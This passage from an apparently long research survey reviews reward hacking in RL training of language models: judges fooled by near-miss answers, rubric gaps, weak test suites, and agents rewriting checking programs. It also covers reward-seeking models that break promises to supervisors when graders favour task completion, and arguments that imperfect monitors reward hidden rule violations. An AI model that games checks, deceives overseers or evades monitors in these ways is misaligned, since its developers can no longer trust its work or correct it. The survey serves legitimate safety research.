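A stronger judge therefore greatly reduces this kind of exploitation, although it costs more to run on every response. It is less clear how much exploitation remained. On a separate set of responses graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may have been correct. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

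GPT-5.4 described why the judge had wrongly credited each of 53,447 criteria, and its descriptions fell into three groups. The examples here are illustrative.

| Judging error | The criterion requires | The response offers | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | The dose and how often to take it | Only the dose | 36.0% |
| Treating something unstated as stated | A warning not to drink alcohol | Advice to take "the usual precautions" | 34.6% |
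| Matching the topic instead of the claim | Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | A remark that pregnancy affects the blood | 29.4% |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy wrote more of the near misses that both judges already tended to accept, and apparently didn't need to find new ways to fool them.

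Judges can also be unreliable when they grade an agent's actions. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. When a language model alone judged 450 attempts that people had labelled, 47 percent of those it accepted were failures. The researchers also report "judge-hacking", where an agent gains credit by exploiting the judge, and they added safeguards against it to their own checker, which combines a judge with exact checks. Only about 1 percent of the attempts this checker accepted were failures.

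### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical run with the strong judge by asking the panel to compare the trained model's responses with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it did not.

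The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement that might spoil it. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

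The imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly by changing the balance to see whether quality would recover. The comparison was also somewhat tilted against long answers, because the instructions for judging without a rubric included a rule to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

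A stronger judge reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points after training with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. HealthBench's rubric score rose despite this decline because it has the same kind of blind spot.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find gaps in a rubric before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model write a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. In one example, the rubric requires only the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. If another model confirms the defect, a repair model rewrites the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the revision preserves the other valid criteria. The cycle runs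 for up to seven rounds.

On nine sets of response pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics favoured the better response 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 74.0 percent for rubrics from the best competing method and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent.

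Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models with rubrics from five methods. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This is encouraging because padding is a common way to exploit a rubric, but the researchers did not measure exploitation during training. RubricArmor also needs many model calls for each rubric, and if the model that confirms defects makes a mistake, the rubric can get worse.

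### When the rubric never changes

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. Many rubrics also share generic criteria such as "well-organised", so a template that satisfies one such criterion can earn credit on thousands of prompts.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to test questions not used in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Claude's score on medical questions peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 percent. A constant difference in strictness could not explain why one score fell while the other rose. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600.

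Their remedy removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge marks the full rubric in a single call anyway, so this dropout requires no extra judging.

The method may help because it makes a narrow advantage less reliable. Suppose two responses each score 4 points above their group's average, one through a single criterion worth 4 points and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has a 50 percent chance of removal, both leads average 2 points. But the narrow lead is either 4 or 0, while the broad lead is between 1 and 3 about 88 percent of the time. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it causes the gains.

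The table gives Claude's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Model size and test | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

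Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science, the 8B model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peaks were similar, so a team that stopped training at the peak would gain much less from dropout. On medicine, the 8B model did slightly worse with 60 percent of the criteria dropped than with the full rubric.

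The medical gains may also be largely due to chance. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout settings, the 4B model on medicine with about half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 percent and the other 23.1 percent, against 23.2 percent for the full rubric. The gains on science are larger, especially for the 8B model, but each comes from a single run.

Dropout can also be less effective when criteria repeat each other, because one copy may stay in the reward when the other is dropped. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point difference is against the weaker of the two 4B runs of ordinary dropout, and Block Dropout scored slightly lower than the stronger one.

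### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping can help here, as it does with majority voting, but the training reward won't show when quality peaks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the reward kept rising almost to the end of training. Three frontier models could track quality, but they are expensive to run on every criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal called the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then measure how likely the same policy would be to write those responses without the rubric:

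gap = average per token of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, that token contributes about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the contribution shrinks to about −0.11. A gap closer to zero means that the policy, without seeing the rubric, writes more like it would if it could see it. The responses it writes with the rubric are a useful target because they are already good before training. According to the panel, the policy initially met about 75 percent of the medical criteria by weight when it could see them, but only 25 percent when it couldn't.

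The gap followed the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In each run, it was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the practical benefit was modest. For policies of three sizes trained on medicine with the weak judge, using the gap to decide when to stop led to panel scores at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward led to scores between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best.

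Training logs can also be used to detect hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a language model agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from the six CHERRL runs with hacking, but not the separate scores for quality and bias. The best version of the agent dated the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Monitors that examined responses one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single response that praises itself may look harmless, and the problem becomes obvious only when late responses are compared with early ones. However, each run contained only one planted bias, which is simpler than the mixture of flaws in a real judge.

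The self-internalization gap cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it measures progress towards responses written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the final checkpoint, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model to that checkpoint.

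## How training exploits errors in outcome checks

Flattery has no effect on an outcome check, but the check covers only what its author thought to test. Work that passes for the wrong reason earns the same reward as correct work, so training can make both more common.

### Passing without doing the task

The check often has too few tests. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that researchers often use for training, has about three tests per exercise, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an empty list or a negative number. In larger projects, gaps in the tests allow more elaborate tricks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes an accepted fix that recognised the random numbers the tests would use and looked up the answers in a stored table.

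A check can also accept a right answer that rests on wrong reasons. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules would allow or block an agent's action. The rules were programs, so the researchers could compute exactly which facts mattered to each decision. A check that looked only at the decision ranked good explanations above bad ones no better than chance. Because nearly every attempt contained the right decision, the check stopped being useful for training almost at once, and 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal. With this check, explanation quality stayed at about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is best, while training on the exact reasons raised it to 0.87.

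Finally, an answer can fit every case in the check without stating the rule behind them. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a logical rule that explained the labels. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, the rule might be that trains with a red car go east. A model can instead answer "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". A check that only applies the answer to the given trains accepts both answers.

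To tell real rules from lists of names, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list doesn't. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which their developers trained with RLVR, sometimes submitted lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. All of these are now older models. Lists became more common on harder puzzles and when GPT-5-mini used more reasoning effort. It submitted none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers were lists disguised as rules, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 1_1" and so on for every eastbound train.

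These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison can't show what caused the lists. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with the same method, changing only the check used as the reward. With the original check, the model's score became higher than its score under renaming partway through training, and the gap kept growing. The gap stayed near zero when the renaming check was the reward. This is good evidence that the weak check caused the shortcut, though only for one kind of puzzle.

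### How often coding tests accept a wrong fix

Rajan measured how many coding tasks have tests that a wrong fix can pass. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of the SWE-bench bug reports. An attacking model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the known correct fix and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently on any input.

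With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4 percent of the tasks were hackable. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported 28.6 percent (14 tasks), but on three of those tasks the only "wrong" patches that passed turned out to be the correct fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, 57.8 percent were hackable. In R2E-Gym, a set of tasks built for training, between 2 and 4 of 16 were hackable.

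The 57.8 percent rate is too high an estimate of the danger for two reasons. A patch can behave differently from the known fix and still be acceptable, and the difference appeared in a case that the bug report described on only 21.8 percent of tasks. The attacker also saw part of the correct fix, which a policy in training would not. When the attacker didn't have that part, the rate fell to 32 percent.

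Agents that are trying to fix the bug exploit the tests much less often than an attacker can. Rajan examined 873 accepted attempts from the training data of the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4 percent, the patch gave a different result from the correct fix on a case in the bug report, and a reviewing model classified 6.9 percent of all the attempts as wrong. The share classified as wrong was 5.4 percent in R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3 percent in a newer set from NVIDIA. No person labelled any of these cases, and a second reviewing model was stricter than the first, so the true rates are uncertain.

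Tests can also reject correct patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, another training set, and found that 1,091 had tests that could do this, for example because the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned.

### Errors that average out

Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter for training. The optimistic view starts with errors that occur at random. As with a judge, training favours correct answers on average if the check accepts them more often than wrong ones. Statisticians measure this difference with the Youden index:

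Youden index = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A check that gives the wrong verdict 20 percent of the time has an index of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a positive index means that errors mostly slow training without changing where it ends. If the index is zero or negative, more training won't help and may make the policy worse. The paper also notes that, at the same index, false positives often do more damage than false negatives.

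In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and inverted some of the test results at random. With accurate results, the model's average score rose from 49 to 89 out of 100. The final score was within 1 point of that with up to 20 percent of results inverted, about 2 points lower with 30 percent, and substantially lower with 40 percent. These estimates are imprecise. At 20 percent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

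The errors in this test were also of a mild kind. Each one inverted the results of every attempt in a GRPO group, which reverses the direction of that group's update. If this happens with probability *p*, the average update is

(1 − *p*) × correct update − *p* × correct update = (1 − 2*p*) × correct update

At a rate of 20 percent, training still moves in the right direction on average, but with 60 percent of the strength. Inverting the results of just 10 percent of individual attempts instead lowered the model's best score from 0.90 to 0.86, although the researchers ran this version only twice.

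Real test suites repeat the same errors. If a wrong program passes the three tests for an exercise once, it will pass them at every later step, so later checks never offset the mistaken reward. Plesner and colleagues point out that their random errors do not represent errors of this kind.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied these persistent errors in a real test suite. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. One copy's reward came from the original tests, and the other's came from a stronger set with about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the threshold for a meaningful difference before seeing the results.

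On exercises that neither copy had trained on, the copy trained with the stronger tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, half the preregistered threshold of 1.5.

During training, the weak tests nonetheless rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the stronger tests. Zhang checked all of them and found real bugs in about 48 percent. Many of the others failed because of faults in the stronger tests, which sometimes rejected correct code or used invalid inputs.

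Two further results suggest that training wasn't teaching the model to exploit the tests. First, the share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not grow during training. It also didn't grow in longer, 800-step runs with two other small models, although the data for one were too noisy to rule out a modest rise. Second, untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing mistakes through.

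This is reassuring about MBPP, but less so about training in general. Both copies gained less than 3 points on new MBPP exercises, so training had not changed either one much. The exercises are short, and the model had no way to tamper with the tests.

### Errors that training amplifies

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in a check for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate check, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B from about 20 to 90 percent. The planted errors had very different effects:

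| Error in the check | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

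Wrongly rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid the rejections. In an extreme case, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

When the check accepted answers that were close to correct, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that passed. By about step 50, almost all of its wrong answers did. Every attempt in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. The policy kept the arithmetic it had already learned but stopped improving.

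The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A response that began with "Certainly" usually did the sum properly. To include "python", the model wrote code that looked like a calculation and then made up the code's output, so training rewarded the model for no longer doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average advantage that responses containing a pattern would have had under an accurate check. Suppose 20 percent of all responses are correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.4, so a correct response has an advantage of 2 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If 30 percent of the responses with a certain phrase are correct, their average is

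0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = 0.25

If only 5 percent are correct, the average is about −0.38. In experiments with many phrases, common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average usually disappeared before causing harm.

A check's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how training will end. In one comparison, the researchers changed the check that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side, either too high or too low. This version accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

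All of these errors were planted, and a word that guarantees a reward on every problem is an unusually large flaw. *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), has a flaw closer to those in real coding environments, where agents can sometimes edit the tests. The model receives one file with a Countdown puzzle and another with the program that checks the solution. It can solve the puzzle, or it can change the target number or rewrite the checking program to always report success.

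When the researchers trained eight models directly on this task, only two learned to cheat. They then added a common first step, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the check, a filter meant to ensure quality. In about 1.2 percent of the solutions they kept, o4-mini had cheated by changing the test or the problem, usually after failing to find a solution.

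After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and both cheated on more than 96 percent of the problems in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated despite the same preparation, and most of the smaller models cheated much less than the two Qwen models. In a separate experiment with three small models and 2,000 examples, raising the share of examples that contained cheats made the models start cheating earlier.

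Fewer than 200 examples were enough to start widespread cheating in some models but not in others. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checking program, while a model that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the target number.

### Why some wrong answers spread

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose an explanation for these conflicting results in *Wrong the Same Way*. They start from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. According to this formula, the trained model keeps the original model's ratio of correct to wrongly accepted answers, so it only inherits wrong answers from the original model.

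Real training departs from the formula because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When the check rewards a wrong answer on one problem, the update can make that answer more likely on others. If the check rejects the answer there, the resulting updates make it less likely, including on the problem where it earns a reward.

A simplified calculation shows which effect wins. Suppose the policy passes the check with probability *V* on every problem, and the check accepts a certain wrong answer on a share *u* of the problems. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − *V* where the check accepts it and −*V* where the check rejects it. If the model gives this answer equally often on all problems, the average push is

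*u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V* = *u* − *V*

When the policy passes 60 percent of the time, a wrong answer that the check accepts on 80 percent of problems gets a push of +0.2, and one it accepts on 10 percent gets a push of −0.5. As the pass rate rises, it exceeds the acceptance rates of more wrong answers, so training can first encourage an answer and later suppress it. This push is only one part of the update, and Li and colleagues found that the other parts were about as large.

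The researchers tested the idea on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The policy was a network with about 100,000 parameters that chose among the 100 two-digit answers from 00 to 99. On every problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They changed only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, so the number of errors in the check stayed constant. They measured the hack fraction, which is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over the problems.

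| | Hack fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.128 | 44% |
| After training, a different wrong answer on each problem | 0.025 | 97% |
| After training, the same wrong answer on all 64 problems | 0.160 | 84% |

Training suppressed wrong answers that the check accepted on only one problem, but was much less effective against the wrong answer it accepted on every problem. When each problem had its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer across problems made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that sharing weights across problems caused the effect.

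The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is not reliable by itself, because it is smaller than the uncertainty in the average and five of the ten runs ended with a hack fraction below 0.128. Whether wrong answers became more common than before training depended on the step size, which is how far each update moves the weights. With steps three times as large, the hack fraction for the shared wrong answer rose in every run, by 0.60 on average. Single-problem wrong answers still became rarer at that setting, but they became more common with even larger steps. At every step size at which training worked, wrong answers shared by more problems increased more, or decreased less, than those shared by fewer.

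The idea fits the earlier experiments fairly well. Rewriting the checking program in *Countdown-Code* works on every puzzle, and the trigger words that Egashira and colleagues planted worked on every problem. Both tricks spread. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP exercise, however, is useless on the next. The fact that a trick works on every problem can't explain why only "python" destroyed the model's accuracy. That also depends on what the model stops doing when it adopts the trick.

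Li and colleagues call their account a hypothesis because nobody has measured how widely the accepted errors were shared in the earlier studies. In their own experiment, single-problem errors became much rarer, but in the main model that Zhang trained they stayed about as common as before, which doesn't fully fit the account.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that few experiments trained large models or ran for long. Apart from the tiny network, nearly all the trained models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps. A larger model might make fewer ordinary mistakes that a weak test would reward, but it might also be better at finding tricks that work everywhere. The only hint here about stronger models is that GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer.

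### Repairing a check before training

Developers can look for errors in outcome checks before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted fairly well which exercises would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the errors came from 18 of the 250 exercises, so a team could repair a few test suites first. However, the audit needs a stronger set of tests, and a team that already has one could simply train on it.

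Another approach is fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with awkward inputs to see what goes wrong. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to reward checks by generating hundreds of wrong responses and comparing what a careless check and a strict one accepted. One of the checks examined tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent uses software. Adding requirements one at a time steadily reduced the share of wrong calls it accepted:

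| Requirement added | Wrong tool calls accepted |
|---|---|
| The required fields are present | 87% |
| The tool is the right one | 75% |
| The values in the fields are right | 37% |
| There are no extra fields | 25% |
| No field appears twice | 12% |
| The response contains nothing but the call | 0% |

For mathematics, the careless check accepted 83 percent of wrong responses because it took the first number it found as the answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23 percent. The final 0 percent in the table covers only the errors that Ray thought to generate, and strict checks can reject good answers in an unusual format. Ray also planted the bugs and used simple search programs instead of a language model. In every trial, these programs fooled the careless mathematics and tool-call checks within four tries, so such bugs are at least easy to find.

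Adding tests can repair a coding task whose existing tests accept bad patches, but the new tests can be wrong too. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known bad patches, the correct fix failed 62 percent of the tests that gave a clear result, so using them would have penalized correct work. An AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan's later procedure keeps a test only if the correct fix passes it and the bad patch fails it. This procedure produced a working test for 290 of 324 bad patches in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

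Even after extensive repairs, a benchmark can still accept wrong solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used automated audits and human engineers to revise a coding benchmark of 731 tasks. It also blocked network access, because a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 tasks, yet an attacking model still passed 23 of 100 sampled tasks with a wrong patch.

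Which errors developers fix can matter, not only how many. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their multiplication check that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed the wrong answer shared by all 64 problems, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each problem. Accuracy after training was 99 percent with the first repair and 91 percent with the second, and with larger steps the gap grew to 38 points. At least in this small setting, a developer who can't fix every error should start with the mistakes that the model makes and the check accepts across many problems.

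### Correcting the reward during training

A perfect check may be impractical to use at every step but feasible now and then. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty check with an accurate one. Using the accurate check once every ten steps got the models past most of the plateaus, but it only slowed the collapse caused by a harmful trigger word. Preventing that collapse required the accurate check at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger word, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

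*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that detecting a check's errors requires some information beyond the check's verdicts. Two training runs can have the same check, responses and rewards even if every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Their training records are then identical, so no monitor that relies only on the verdicts can tell the runs apart. A person or model that reads the responses may still notice a problem, but only by using its own knowledge of what a correct response looks like.

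The proposed remedy, projected audit correction, uses correctness labels for a sample of the accepted responses. The training system uses the responses labelled wrong to compute a change to the weights that would make such responses less likely. It then removes the part of that change that would affect how often the check accepts the policy's responses, and adds the rest to the normal update. Suppose that, out of every 100 responses, the check accepts 35 correct ones and 25 wrong ones. If the correction reduces the accepted wrong responses to 20 and the total accepted stays at 60, the accepted correct responses must rise to 40.

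Moya and colleagues tried this with Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing digits by given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included copied hints, which made the shortcut easy to find. After ordinary GRPO training, the check accepted 99.4 percent of responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when the system audited every accepted response, and 95.2 percent when it audited a quarter of them.

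The method worked very well here, but auditing a quarter of all accepted responses would be expensive if specialists had to do it. The guarantee also assumes that the audited errors are representative of the rest and that the check never rejects correct work, which is often untrue of coding tests. Mistakes by the auditors would weaken the correction.

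## What each signal teaches beyond the training task

An agent that earns its reward by editing a test file may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned to look for whatever determines its score. Its training record would look the same either way. The difference appears on new tasks, and it matters most where nobody checks the work or where the agent can access systems it should leave alone.

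### Exploiting a reward and aiming at it

Reward hacking describes what a model does. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. The grader can be an outcome check, a judge or a monitor. Meinke (2026) separates the two terms with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A game-playing agent that spun its boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A coding agent that could hard-code the expected test results, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking. If it hard-codes them because it decides that would score higher, it is doing both.

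The agent that holds back is the hardest to detect because it behaves exactly as its developers want. More training on the same tasks won't correct it, since an agent that correctly predicts its grader's judgments already gets full reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research tell such models apart by changing what the models believe about the grader. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because capable models may recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that the user would want.

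Instead, they fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as though certain facts were true. One set described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and company leaders who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the measure:

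grader gap = share of outputs with the feature when the grader prefers it − share when the grader prefers the opposite

If the first copy writes list comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap is 30 points. If the model instead follows the company's leaders, the gap is negative. If the documents only make list comprehensions more likely in general, both copies write them more often and the gap stays near zero.

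OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gained its capabilities in a reinforcement learning run that came before any safety training. The researchers tested the model at several stages of that run. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap tended to grow from stage to stage, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

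| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was very honest only when it believed honesty would be rewarded. The 87 percent rate was close to the model's rate before it read any documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early model, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

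Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have missed some of this behaviour. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about a grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model returned 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

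Højmark and colleagues also tested the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. That version's average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. Learning to cheat on tests can therefore come with a broader tendency to follow graders' preferences, even on harmless questions of coding style.

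The o3 results come from a single training run and measure the combined effect of all its rewards, so they may not apply to every model trained on outcome checks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Helff and colleagues had found Olmo 3 submitting lists of train names instead of rules, so it may be an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking. Reward-seeking may also require a more capable model or much more reinforcement learning.

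### Why training might favour reward-seeking

An outcome check ignores circumstances that a person would consider. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a selection process by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. A manager may want an agent to finish a job in most situations, but not when that means deleting a colleague's files. If an automated scorer checks only whether the job is finished, it rewards finishing in both cases.

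Developers can add a monitor that penalises violations, but Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that an imperfect monitor can leave the agent with a reason to break rules. In a simple version of the argument, breaking a rule pays if

increase in the chance of success × task reward > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an agent completes a task 90 percent of the time if it breaks a rule and 30 percent if it doesn't. If the task reward is 1 and the penalty for a detected violation is 2, breaking the rule earns more reward on average whenever the monitor detects fewer than 30 percent of violations. With a monitor that detects 40 percent, the agent does better by obeying. But if the agent then learns to hide its violations and detection falls to 20 percent, breaking the rule earns an average of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for obeying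 it. More training can therefore make the agent less safe, because the agent also practices evading the monitor.

Baum extends the argument to reasoning that isn't graded. An agent that convinces itself a rule doesn't apply will complete more tasks than one that takes the rule seriously. Training then reinforces the self-serving reasoning along with the actions it led to. Extra training on following rules may not fix this if the agent can distinguish it from ordinary tasks, because the agent can learn to respect the rules only during that training.

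A small calculation gives a sense of how quickly a habit would spread, which these arguments about incentives don't show. Suppose 10 percent of a policy's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and those attempts pass 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the rest. If each round of training keeps only the successes and the next policy imitates them, the odds of such reasoning grow by a factor of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 per round. Its share of attempts reaches about 12 percent after one round, 41 percent after ten and 81 percent after twenty, even if the reasoning itself is never graded.

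Real training differs from this calculation because pass rates change and several habits grow or shrink together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. It is meant to let developers find and remove the pressure behind a bad trait, instead of training against the trait itself.

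Reinforcement learning on more varied tasks may also make reward-seeking more likely, as *Physics of RL* argues using a mathematical toy model. The intuition is that working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one.

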